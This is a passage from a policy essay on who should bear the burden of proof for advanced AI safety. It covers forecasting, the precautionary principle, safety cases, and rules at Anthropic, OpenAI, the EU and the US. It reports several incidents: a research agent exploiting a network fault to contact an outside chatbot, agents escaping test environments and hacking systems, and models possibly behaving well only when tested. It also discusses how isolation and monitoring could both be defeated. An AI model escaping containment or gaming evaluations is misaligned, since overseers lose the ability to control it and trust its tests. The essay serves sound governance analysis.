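To support the second premise, they consider how a forecaster might persuade a sceptic. An insurer can use records of similar drivers to estimate the chance of a car accident, but no past cases resemble extinction by AI. Astronomers have never recorded a giant asteroid strike, but they can extrapolate from thousands of small ones using well-understood physics. No comparable theory covers technology and politics. That leaves personal judgment, which varies widely. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the AI expert at the 75th percentile gave a 12% chance of extinction by AI by 2100, while the superforecaster at the 75th percentile gave 1%, and the lowest quarter of superforecasters gave almost zero.

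They argue that a good track record can't settle whom to trust either. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. If both forecast events of every degree of likelihood, a standard scoring rule would need on the order of a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the first is better. A forecaster could therefore greatly exaggerate rare dangers without anyone noticing.

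The calculation is less damaging than it looks, because it mixes rare events with common ones. Checking only the rare events would reveal the second forecaster's error much faster. Of 2,000 events to which that forecaster gives a 1% chance, only about 10 would happen, while the forecasts imply 20. A bigger problem, which Narayanan and Kapoor are right to raise, is that skill at forecasting rare earthquakes or defaults may not carry over to superintelligence.

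They want governments to adopt policies that make sense across a range of risk estimates and do some good "even if the risk is negligible". But they reject restrictions on AI development, which they think are more likely to increase the danger. In a footnote, they say they look hard for reasons why estimates might be too high, and set aside reasons why they might be too low, because people who want to restrict freedom rely on high estimates and so bear a heavier burden of evidence.

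One reader replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions would raise it, and that a policy should also do well if the risk turns out to be high. This is a good reply to the claim about what restrictions would do, but it doesn't answer the argument from legitimacy, which is that coercion needs a special justification and leaving people alone doesn't.

Appeals to legitimacy can also support restricting developers. A citizen who reasonably thinks that a company has a 10% chance of killing her can reject the belief that it is harmless, and a government that lets the company go ahead is relying on that belief. Narayanan and Kapoor need a reason to treat restricting a developer, but not exposing everyone else to the risk, as coercion that requires justification. The presumption of liberty might provide one, but again, it carries less weight when other people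 are in danger.

Another reader pointed out that estimates of catastrophic AI risk depend on what people do about it. An asteroid has some chance of hitting the Earth if everyone ignores it, but AI risk has no natural baseline without safety work, because companies have commercial reasons to make their AI controllable. Someone who forecasts a 2% risk may be assuming that governments will act, so it would be a mistake to treat that forecast as a reason for governments to do nothing.

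### When nobody knows

An unknown risk isn't necessarily a low one. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, illustrates this with a six-sided die. You have seen three sides, one with a star and two blank. You have evidence of a star on only one side, which gives a one in six chance of rolling a star. Only two sides are definitely blank, so as many as four could have stars, which gives a chance of four in six. If the unseen sides are like the ones you have seen, the chance is one in three. All three figures are reasonable answers to slightly different questions.

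Lohn calls the evidence for an outcome "Belief" and whatever the evidence against it leaves open "Plausibility". The gap between them is ignorance. An expert who gives catastrophe a probability of 25% might have strong evidence on both sides, 25% for it and 75% against. An expert with almost no evidence, 0.1% for and 0.3% against, could give the same answer because the ratio is the same.

These terms also show when the burden of proof matters. Suppose a regulator tolerates a risk of up to 5%. If critics have the burden, the regulator blocks a system only when the evidence for catastrophe is above 5%. If developers have it, the regulator allows a system only when the evidence leaves open less than a 5% possibility of catastrophe. The first two rows of the table use Lohn's figures, and the third is an added illustration.

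| Evidence for catastrophe | Evidence against | Unknown | If critics have the burden | If developers have the burden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 75% | 0% | Block | Block |
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 99.6% | Allow | Block |
| 1% | 96% | 3% | Allow | Allow |

The burden changes the decision only in the middle row, where many people would put superintelligence. This row also shows a drawback of putting the burden on developers. Any sufficiently new technology starts with a large unknown share, so a regulator who counted all ignorance as danger would block it even if nobody had a specific reason to fear it. Supporters of the split burden therefore ask critics to show a credible danger first.

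### Whether demanding proof amounts to a ban

Critics of requiring developers to prove safety often say that the requirement amounts to a ban, because nobody knows what a proof of safety for a very powerful AI would look like. If officials enforced the rule literally, all development would stop. Otherwise, they might accept something irrelevant, such as thousands of pages that only a firm with a large legal department could write, or proof of some narrow point, for instance that a model never uses a racial slur.

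*AI Risk Skepticism* (2021) puts the burden of proof on developers, both when they release a system and for as long as it operates, but accepts that complete proof is unlikely in some fields. The objection that developers cannot prove safety is therefore fair if proof means certainty, but much weaker if they only have to make a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A developer can argue that a weak system lacks the abilities needed to cause a catastrophe, or that confinement and monitoring would stop a stronger one from doing serious damage. Neither argument is likely to work for a system that can outthink the people guarding it, so the developer would need good evidence about its goals, which nobody can yet provide.

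The rule would thus permit many AI systems and, for now, prohibit superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares would welcome that result. A critic who objects to it has to show that a ban would be wrong even though nobody can show that the system is safe, which returns the debate to the earlier arguments about liberty and the harm of delay.

How safe a system must be depends on the standard of proof. Some people want developers to prove safety "beyond a reasonable doubt", the strict standard used in criminal courts. If that meant 95% confidence, it would still allow a system with a one-in-20 chance of killing everyone. The ordinary civil standard would be absurd here, since it would permit any risk below 50%.

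Agreeing on a numerical limit for risk avoids this problem. Society could decide, for example, that no system may have more than a one-in-1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. People would still argue over the limit, but they could adjust it to the size of the harm and the benefits, as the threshold formula requires. The limit would have to cover all systems together, because if regulators allowed a 1% risk for each of 20 systems, and the risks were independent, the total chance of catastrophe would be about 18%.

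A numerical safety standard is useful only if somebody can check whether a system meets it. To be 95% confident from testing alone that a system fails less than once in 1,000 trials, an engineer needs about 3,000 trials without a failure. Nobody can run that many trials of a superintelligence if one failure could cause an irreversible catastrophe, so a developer would have to rely on indirect evidence, such as tests on weaker systems.

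Indirect evidence limits how much safety a developer can show. Suppose a regulator starts with a 5% estimate that a system is dangerous, and the best available safety evidence is ten times as probable if the system is safe as if it is dangerous. That evidence lowers the estimate to about 0.5%. A developer who produced it would meet a 1% limit, but a 0.1% limit would amount to a ban until someone invented better tests. A legislature that intends a ban should therefore say so. Otherwise, it should find out what evidence developers could produce before it sets the limit.

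### The precautionary principle

People who want caution before proof often appeal to the precautionary principle. Governments adopted a weak form of it in the 1992 Rio Declaration, agreeing that a lack of full scientific certainty should not be a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible environmental damage. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that AI meets this condition because so many leading experts are alarmed. It compares the experts' position to that of small island states in the climate negotiations of the 1990s, which said they did not have "the luxury of waiting for conclusive proof".

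Expert alarm is a reasonable test of whether a threat deserves attention, but even when a threat passes that test, the weak precautionary principle demands very little. It rules out one excuse, lack of proof, for letting developers build superintelligence without restrictions, and leaves open whether a pause would be cost-effective. The principle also applies to the risks of a pause. If a pause might drive the work into secret military projects, governments should guard against that without waiting for proof that it will happen.

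The strong form, according to the Cato Institute's *Paralyzing Principle*, reverses the burden of proof and isn't limited to serious or irreversible damage. *AI Risk Skepticism* borrows a definition that keeps that limit but calls for precautions even if the harm is unlikely and its link to an activity is weak. In *Precautions & nature*, Sunstein (2008) sums up the general idea as avoiding steps that will create a risk of harm and being cautious until someone has established safety.

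The legal scholar Cass Sunstein is the precautionary principle's best-known critic. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), he objects that the strong form "leads in no direction at all". Where people want to use it, every option creates some risk, including regulation and doing nothing, so a rule against creating risks forbids them all. For example, the strong principle forbids building a superintelligence until its developers show that it is safe, because it might kill everyone. But a pause might leave people to die of diseases that AI could have cured, so its supporters would also have to show that pausing is safe.

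*Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics* (Sachs 2011) defends the strong precautionary principle as a shift in the burden of proof on safety, which makes firms research the dangers of what they sell. On this reading the principle gives a clear answer, because a company must show that a new activity is safe before it gets permission, and a regulator who refuses has nothing to prove. But the principle avoids paralysis only by treating the risks of the new activity differently from the risks of going without it. That may be justified for a pesticide when farmers have alternatives, but it is harder to justify to someone whose only hope is a treatment that doesn't exist yet.

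Sunstein supports some precaution. His book *Laws of Fear* (2005) proposes a narrower anti-catastrophe principle for the worst dangers when people can't assign probabilities to them. Under this principle, people should give special weight to avoiding the worst outcome, while still considering the precautions' costs and the dangers they create. The principle counts against building a superintelligence if extinction is a serious possibility. It would count against a pause only if the pause threatened a comparable catastrophe or cost so much that people could not reasonably accept it.

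The philosopher Stephen Gardiner tried to specify when extreme caution is right, which Jeffrey had admitted he couldn't do. Gardiner's proposal, from 2006, uses conditions that John Rawls had set for maximin, which, like minimax, picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. People should follow it only if:

- they have no reliable probabilities, or good reason to distrust the ones they have;
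- they care relatively little about what they could gain beyond the minimum that the cautious option guarantees;
- the other options could have outcomes they cannot accept;
- the outcomes they are considering are realistic, which rules out far-fetched disasters.

For superintelligence, the condition about probabilities is easy to defend, since expert estimates range from almost zero to near certainty. Extinction is unacceptable to most people, and alarm among AI researchers is some evidence that it is realistic. The condition about gains is doubtful. A healthy 25-year-old in a rich country might regard the life she already expects as good enough, but a man with a fatal illness would not, because the cautious option guarantees him only an early death.

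A critic of pausing can try to apply the same conditions in reverse, with permanent stagnation as the unacceptable outcome. wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, argues that a pause now would probably turn into an "AI winter", because AI progress depends on steadily improving chips and enormous investment, which would be hard to restart once investors lose confidence. On this view, never developing superintelligence would be worse than a moderate risk of extinction.

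Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, finds this fear baffling. She compares it to a person on fire who doesn't want the flames put out in case they can never get warm again. If the technology is as good as its supporters believe, people will probably return to it. wolajacy's own account partly supports her, since better chips would keep making AI cheaper to build even after investors left. That makes a delay of many years more likely than a permanent end.

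Maximin also wouldn't favour building even if stagnation were unacceptable, because building could lead to extinction, which is worse. Pausing loses this advantage if it could also end in extinction, for instance because a secret project launches a system with no safety work. The worst outcomes would then be equally bad, and people would have to compare how likely each one is, which they can't do under Gardiner's conditions.

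### Evidence that arrives too late

Some facts about superintelligence may become clear only once it exists. Geoffrey Irving worked on safety at OpenAI and DeepMind and was chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute before he joined Resolution, a nonprofit that researches how to align superintelligence. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, a TIME essay published on 3 October, Irving (2026) puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%. He doesn't claim that the number is precise. It reflects several basic disputes that he thinks nobody can resolve until it is too late to change course, so he wants a pause now.

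Irving had explained the difficulty in June, in an interview with Reed (2026) for the 80,000 Hours podcast. He thinks AI companies' plans for controlling superintelligence could work. But all their evidence comes from systems still below human level in important ways, and he expects behaviour to change when systems become better than their supervisors. He recalls a DeepMind model from around 2022 that had learned to answer factual questions without being racist. When the team also taught it to write poetry, its factual answers stayed polite, but it readily wrote horribly racist poems.

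That fault was easy to see, and Irving grants that better models tend to carry good behaviour over to new tasks more reliably. But he worries that a serious enough failure of alignment may be permanent, whereas a developer whose experiment produces a weak model can try again.

If Irving is right, requiring decisive evidence of danger means allowing the system to be built, because that evidence would arrive only with the disaster. Suppose a regulator initially puts the risk of catastrophe at 5%, and the most worrying evidence anyone could find beforehand is five times as likely if catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. Finding that evidence would raise the estimate to about 21%. Critics who had to show that catastrophe was more likely than not would fail, however good their work. Yet a regulator who thought catastrophe nine times as bad as losing the system's benefits should block it at any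 risk above 10%.

The same problem keeps developers from meeting a rule that demands decisive evidence of safety, so late evidence is a reason not to demand certainty from either side. It doesn't support Irving's estimate, because, as Greaves pointed out, an unresolved dispute doesn't automatically imply a 50% chance. Irving's case for a pause requires a judgment that the risk is substantial, though a figure well below 50% might be enough. It also requires people to use the time well. He hopes that theory and small experiments will at least show which alignment methods fail, so that companies could learn what to abandon even without proof that any method is safe.

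A pause in training may sacrifice fewer benefits than it seems to. Irving thinks companies have barely begun to exploit existing models and could keep finding valuable new uses for them for ten years if training stopped. He concedes that stronger models would be better at many things, so a pause would still sacrifice some benefits.

### The debate over evidence-based policy

Since 2024, many opponents of strict AI laws have called for "evidence-based" policy. When California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an AI safety bill in September 2024, he said that regulation must rest on "empirical evidence and science". Some members of Congress had urged him to reject the bill because there was little scientific evidence of mass casualties from advanced models. In an article that year, Rishi Bommasani and 16 other researchers took the more moderate position that risks should meet a high standard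 of evidence before governments make major policy commitments.

Casper and colleagues reply that the demand for evidence can prevent people from gathering it. Companies control much of the information about their systems and choose what to publish. After Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023, for instance, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause. Some harms are also harder to measure than others, and a system with a good record can still be dangerous. The space shuttle *Challenger* had flown nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986. By Laplace's rule of succession, nine successes and no failures still leave a one-in-11 chance that the next flight will fail.

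They also recall that tobacco and fossil fuel companies called for more research in order to delay regulation, and complain that five of the 2024 article's authors had undisclosed ties to industry. Such ties are a good reason to read the article carefully, but they don't show that its standard is wrong, since a company that profits from doubt may still be right that the evidence is weak.

Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with AI, from process rules, which govern how they work. A ban on certain uses is a substantive rule, while a duty to register large models, report accidents or let outsiders assess the risks is a process rule. Weak evidence can be a good reason to postpone substantive rules, but it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because they produce the missing evidence. Casper and colleagues list 15 process measures and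 argue that the leading developers have already promised to take even the most demanding ones.

Opponents answer that these rules will burden companies and lead to stricter ones. Casper and colleagues accept that stricter rules could follow, but only if the information persuades policymakers, and they doubt that a democracy needs protection from information. Their reply is mostly convincing, because although a government can overreact to an alarming report, that risk is a weak reason to prevent the report from being written.

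By June 2025, the distance between the two sides had narrowed. Newsom had asked a group of scholars for advice, and Bommasani was one of the two lead writers of its report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). The report counts theory, simulation and historical comparison as evidence, along with harms already observed, because nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do great damage. Like Casper and colleagues, the group wants rules that generate evidence, including outside evaluations, accident reports and protection for whistleblowers.

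The nuclear example is less helpful for superintelligence because, as Nielsen noted, physicists could explain how a chain reaction would follow, but nobody has a comparable theory of what goals training produces. The example shows that a prediction can be good evidence before any harm occurs, but not that predictions of AI catastrophe are that good. The report also advises governments to concentrate on marginal risk, the danger AI adds beyond that of earlier technologies such as search engines. This works well for something like help with building a weapon, but earlier technologies posed no risk of losing control to a superintelligence, so there is no baseline for comparison.

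The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the remaining disagreement as an "evidence dilemma". Acting early on limited evidence may be useless or harmful, but waiting may leave society exposed. The dilemma is worse when the companies facing regulation supply most of the evidence. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) warns of "information capture", in which such companies gain control over a regulator's decisions by submitting large amounts of complex information.

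Governments also tend to ask for evidence about only one side of the decision. *Regulating AI* (2026) examined reports by US state government committees and found that the committees treated AI as unavoidable, gave industry disproportionate influence, and rarely considered slowing or refusing it. It raises the question of what evidence of benefit would justify the spread of AI. The cures that optimists promise are also predictions. A regulator who accepts them based on theory and early results can't consistently refuse to consider predictions of catastrophe that have similar support.

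Better reporting could shrink the unknown share, in Lohn's terms, perhaps enough to make the burden of proof irrelevant for many systems. But it can't provide facts that can be learned only by building a superintelligence. Even if a company registered its model, admitted outside testers and reported every accident, the regulator might still not know whether the next system would stay under control.

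## How laws and AI companies assign the burden

Existing rules already determine what happens when nobody can tell whether the next system will stay under control, often without mentioning a burden of proof. Where a rule places the burden depends on who must produce evidence, how strong it has to be, who judges it, and what happens if it is inconclusive.

In the United States, a drug company has to test a new medicine and send the results to the Food and Drug Administration before selling it. Since 1962 the company has needed "substantial evidence" from well-controlled studies that the drug works, as well as evidence that it is safe. In practice, "safe" means that the benefits outweigh the risks for the patients who will take it, so the agency may approve a cancer drug with side effects it would reject in a cold remedy. The agency's scientists judge the evidence. If it is inconclusive, the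 company can't sell the drug but can run another trial and apply again.

A company that makes toasters needs no such permission. It must meet applicable safety standards and report a dangerous defect when it learns of one, but the Consumer Product Safety Commission mostly acts after people have been hurt. To force a recall, the commission has to show that the product is a substantial hazard, and if the evidence is unclear, the toaster stays on sale. (The rules are stricter for children's products, many of which an independent laboratory has to test before they can be sold.) The system works tolerably well because a faulty toaster harms few people before somebody notices, and the maker can recall the rest.

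Most AI law is closer to the rule for toasters, which companies can sell without first proving to an agency that they are safe. The leading AI companies have promised something closer to the rule for drugs, which requires that proof before sale, except that the companies judge the evidence themselves.

### Safety cases

Under a drug-style rule, an AI developer would have to submit a safety case. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) explain in *Safety cases for frontier AI* that these documents come from industries such as energy, petrochemicals and transport, where regulators used to give companies detailed design rules. After accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics complained that a company could follow such rules without assessing whether its system was safe as a whole. A safety case requires the developer to make that assessment and defend it, and the reviewer assumes the system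 is unsafe until the argument is convincing.

Buhl and colleagues sketch a safety case for an AI model that anyone with a free account can use. In simplified form, it goes:

- Claim: the chance that the model causes an event killing at least 1,000 people is below one in ten million per year.
- Argument: experts have worked out which abilities a model would need to cause such an event, and this model has none of them.
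- Evidence: the experts' report, the results of tests for each ability, reports from outsiders who tried to provoke dangerous behaviour, and a forecast of how much better the model could become after release.

The case also allows for only about a year of improvements in the tools and prompts people use with the model, after which the developer has to write a new case.

The claim is much stronger than this kind of evidence can support. If there is a 1% chance that the tests missed a dangerous ability, and a model with that ability would have a 1% chance of causing such an event each year, the risk is one in 10,000 per year, a thousand times the limit. Buhl and colleagues offer the sketch only as an illustration and don't say it would be good enough. They also report that critics in older industries think safety cases give false assurance, because an adequate one is very hard to write or review.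 There is little evidence on whether safety cases prevent accidents, though most people who work with them think they are effective.

The example relies on an inability argument: the model can't cause a catastrophe, whatever it or its users intend. This was the natural argument for the models of 2024, but it weakens as models improve. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its new model could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The developer of such a model can't make an inability argument about cyberattacks and has to argue instead that safeguards would stop dangerous uses, or that the model would not choose to do harm.

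Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) contains an argument of this newer kind. Its case on misalignment has eight main claims, and only the first, that Anthropic's models are unlikely to be hiding strong abilities, is about inability. Another is that undetected, severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour everywhere is "very unlikely". Anthropic gives four reasons for this, based on its experience with earlier models, its experiments with training meant to produce bad behaviour, how it trained these models, and its tests of them. Each reason alone makes such misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

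Four moderate reasons can add up to a strong one only if they would not all fail together. A model that recognised tests and behaved well in them could mislead Anthropic about itself, and if earlier models had done the same, Anthropic's experience with them would be misleading too. Anthropic lists this possibility among the argument's limitations. Claude, Anthropic's own AI, also reviews the risk assessment in the report. Claude may well spot mistakes in the reasoning, but its approval offers little reassurance to a reader who suspects that Claude is misaligned.

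### Anthropic's rules

Anthropic faced inconclusive evidence as it prepared to release Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* then in force allowed it to release a model with only its ordinary safeguards if the model's abilities were "sufficiently far away" from certain danger thresholds. One threshold was the ability to significantly help people with basic scientific training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Opus 4 did clearly better than its predecessor on related tests, and some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tried.

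According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company had not determined that Opus 4 crossed the threshold, but could not rule it out. It therefore released the model with stronger safeguards, and said it might remove them if further tests showed they were unnecessary. Anthropic thus bore the burden of showing that its model was far enough from the threshold.

That consequence was fairly minor. Anthropic improved its defences against theft of the model and added filters that blocked a narrow range of answers about biological weapons. Customers still got the model, although the filters used somewhat more computing power and sometimes blocked harmless requests. Under the threshold formula, a low probability of danger was enough to justify these precautions because little would be lost if they proved unnecessary. A company will find the same rule much harder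 to follow when the only adequate precaution is not to release the model, or not to train it.

The present policy differs by separating what Anthropic will do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The policy, version 3.4 of the company's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect in July and was still current on its website in December. The industry recommendations are demanding. For instance, developers of AI that could plausibly carry out serious sabotage should make a "strong argument" that it won't do anything that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely. But Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following" these recommendations "unilaterally". Its reason is that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace.

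Anthropic promises to delay in two situations. If it has a highly capable model and is clearly ahead, it will wait until it can make the strong argument or no longer has a significant lead. If every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will wait until its own safety measures are at least as good as theirs. The policy contains no promise to delay in a close race against a careless rival, though the company says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other situations. The pressure to take risks is also greatest in a race, as with the committee's 6–4 vote in *AI 2027*.

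The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that replacing the old policy broke promises that people had relied on when making important decisions. The Centre for the Governance of AI is more sympathetic. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, it concludes that being honest about constraints is better than keeping commitments the company would not follow in practice, but worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Both can be right, because a promise that a company would break under pressure gives the public little protection, but breaking it would still embarrass the company.

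Anthropic's chief executive and its responsible scaling officer decide whether the evidence is good enough. If their case relies heavily on the argument that rivals create the same danger anyway, the board and a separate trust must also approve it. Outside review is required only when a risk report covers a highly capable model and the public version omits important information, although the trust can request a review at other times. Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic. They can publish their disagreements but can't stop a release.

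The policy also treats doubt differently for different dangers. The recommendations on sabotage apply as soon as serious sabotage is plausible. The threshold for automated research is met only when Anthropic determines that its models could replace all its researchers at a competitive cost, or that automation has probably helped double the pace of AI progress. This threshold therefore counts as unmet while Anthropic is in doubt, whereas in 2025 doubt about a threshold led to stronger safeguards.

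In November 2026, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold for automated research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. The day before it told investors this, Anthropic had written that its newest model, Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements are compatible because the one to investors was about where the research is heading rather than a single model. But the requirement for outside review depends on whether a particular model is highly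 capable, and for now Anthropic makes that judgment itself.

### OpenAI's rules

OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* also relies on thresholds. OpenAI promises not to release a model whose dangerous abilities reach the "High" level until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. At the "Critical" level, it must also do this during development. A group of senior employees recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. OpenAI thus sets the standard, supplies the evidence and judges whether the evidence is sufficient.

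Several events in 2026 put pressure on this arrangement. After the July escape from a test environment, OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and reward. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the company was also rewriting its safety rules. In September, OpenAI judged that Astra had become its first model to reach the Critical level for cyberattacks and required stronger safeguards for it.

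Later that month, OpenAI cancelled a model it had planned to release in October. The Stochastic Parrot's *OpenAI Canceled a Model That Didn't Quite Meet Its Own Bar* (2026) identifies it as GPT-6.1 Astra and cites researchers' safety concerns. If narrowly missing the standard was enough to cancel a commercial product, then OpenAI bore the burden of proof in this case. But OpenAI set that standard itself and could lower it, and outsiders can't easily tell how strict it was.

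OpenAI now wants developers to supply evidence earlier. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning on their most advanced models. Ideally these would be full safety cases, but OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star" because each new level of ability brings complications that are hard to foresee. There is a good reason for the timing to differ from drug approval, since an AI model can break out of the system where it is being trained, while a drug in a locked cabinet harms nobody.

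OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) divides a model's life into three stages. In the research stage, the company trains and tests the model in isolation. In internal deployment, employees use it for ordinary work, and it can reach the internet, the company's messages and its source code. In external deployment, the public can use it. Before the model enters a new stage, a safety review has to assess the model and its safeguards. According to the Japanese news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun (2026), OpenAI may stop training or withhold a release if the evidence is insufficient.

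OpenAI doesn't yet think it can rely on alignment alone to prevent harm during research, so it treats research models as untrustworthy and depends mainly on isolation and monitoring. On 20 September, an agent working on a search task found a fault in its network settings and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the job. It then suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. A central control system can now cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

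Isolation failed in that incident but monitoring worked, which is some evidence for having both. But a second safeguard adds little if a model clever enough to defeat one can usually defeat the other, as with the layers of protection in *AI Survival Stories*. A safety case for a more capable model would have to estimate how likely it is that a model able to defeat one could also defeat the other, and one harmless incident doesn't provide enough evidence for that.

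### The European Union

The EU's AI Act explicitly presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ calculations to train it. Systemic risk means roughly a danger large enough to affect the EU as a whole. The developer may argue that its model is an exception, but the presumption stands unless the European Commission accepts the argument.

The developer of a model in this category has stricter duties but can still put it on sale without anyone's approval. It must test the model, assess and reduce the risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. The Commission published a code of practice in July 2025 that describes one way to meet these duties. Signing the code is optional, but companies that refuse must show that they comply by other means.

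Companies that sign agree to set a limit on acceptable risk, allow a safety margin for uncertainty, and proceed with a model only if its risks are within the limit. They have to consider loss of control as well as cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and weapons of mass destruction. A developer who can't tell whether the risk is acceptable should therefore not proceed. But each developer sets its own limit, judges for itself whether its model meets it, and explains that judgment in a report to the Commission's AI Office.

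The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models itself, restrict their sale, and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...*, 2026). But the Act lets it require a developer to reduce a systemic risk only if its evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". The developer has the burden of production from the start, but the Commission has the burden of persuasion when it wants to intervene because of the danger itself, so the model stays on sale if the evidence is inconclusive.

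The Act's first big test may involve models that were never on sale. In December 2026 Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026) mentions that some lawyers think the Act's research exemption covers such testing. If they are right, the law is weakest where the risk of losing control may be greatest, because research models have not yet had all the safety training and checks that come before release.

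### The United States

An executive order of June 2026 called for a "voluntary framework" under which developers would give the federal government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that one exists in practice. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which were unavailable until 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

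If developers need the government's agreement in practice, they bear a burden, but the public can't see what would satisfy it. In early November, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) that officials would not disclose how the framework works. Some secrecy is reasonable, since publishing a test of whether a model helps with cyberattacks could help attackers. But Kaplow argued that much of the value of a standard comes from its effect on behaviour. Developers can't prepare evidence for a standard they don't know, and outsiders can't check whether officials are looking for signs of misalignment or only for ways a foreign rival might use the model.

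The most important state law in force is California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53). Governor Newsom signed it in September 2025, a year after vetoing a stricter bill, and it took effect in January 2026. Large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, publish a report when they release a new model, tell the state about serious safety incidents and protect whistleblowers. The law defines catastrophic risks as risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident, which is far below the scale of catastrophe most of this debate is about.

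The bill Newsom vetoed would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. SB 53 has no such rule. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation, including a company's failure to follow its own plan, but a company whose plan allows for inconclusive evidence can release the model. (New York has passed a similar law, the RAISE Act, which is due to take effect in January 2027.)

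Enforcing companies' own plans gives them a reason to promise less. Both companies already keep their legal obligations separate from their broader safety policies. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers its duties under the California and EU laws, and TensorFeed describes it as the part of OpenAI's safety practices "that the law can actually hold it to". A legislature could weaken this incentive by setting a minimum standard or appointing an outside assessor. OpenAI has backed mandatory national safety rules and a California bill that would create a system of independent safety assessments.

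### Two proposals for stricter rules

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published the *Statement on Superintelligence*, whose signatories include Hinton and Bengio. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and "broad scientific consensus" that it can be done safely and controllably. Anyone who wants to build superintelligence would have the burden of persuasion, and the ban would continue as long as scientists remained divided.

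This standard is stricter than drug approval in that a sizeable minority can prevent a consensus, whereas the Food and Drug Administration can approve a drug that some scientists think is unsafe. If consensus required nine in ten experts to agree, slightly more than a tenth could keep the ban in place indefinitely. Supporters may think that appropriate when the possible harm is extinction, but they would still need to say who counts as an expert and who measures the consensus. The requirement for public support partly answers Häggström's complaint about consent, but it raises the same problem of how a majority should treat people who would die while waiting.

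Dario Amodei's plan is less strict and more specific. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, from November 2026, he argues that the chance of disaster depends on how developers build AI, rather than being fixed like the odds of a dice roll. He therefore wants laws on how they build it, but he opposes a general pause. The leading developers would have to assess the risks, accept outside testing and let evaluators work inside their companies. The government could block risky training. Developers would also have to wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

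The wait would give evaluators time to study each model before it influenced its successor. This would help most if a few months of testing would catch a large share of the dangerous systems, as in the earlier calculation about delay. But if the evidence were still unclear on day 90, the outcome would depend on whether the government had to show danger before blocking training or the developer had to show safety before resuming it.

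Amodei's plan would also help with the problem Anthropic cites for not promising to meet the industry standard alone. A law that applied to every leading developer would make it easier for each to be careful, at least in the countries that adopted it. OpenAI has made a similar argument. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), it wants developers to agree on a series of capability limits and show that they have adequate safeguards before passing each one. It has not specified the first limit or how a developer would pass the check.

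Axios reports in *AI leaders beg* (2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", which is when a regulator serves the companies it is supposed to control. The worry here is that a few rich companies would get rules that keep out competitors. Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk had supported Amodei's earlier call for a slowdown, in September. Rivals would be likely to agree if they all feared a race, but also if they wanted to protect their position together.

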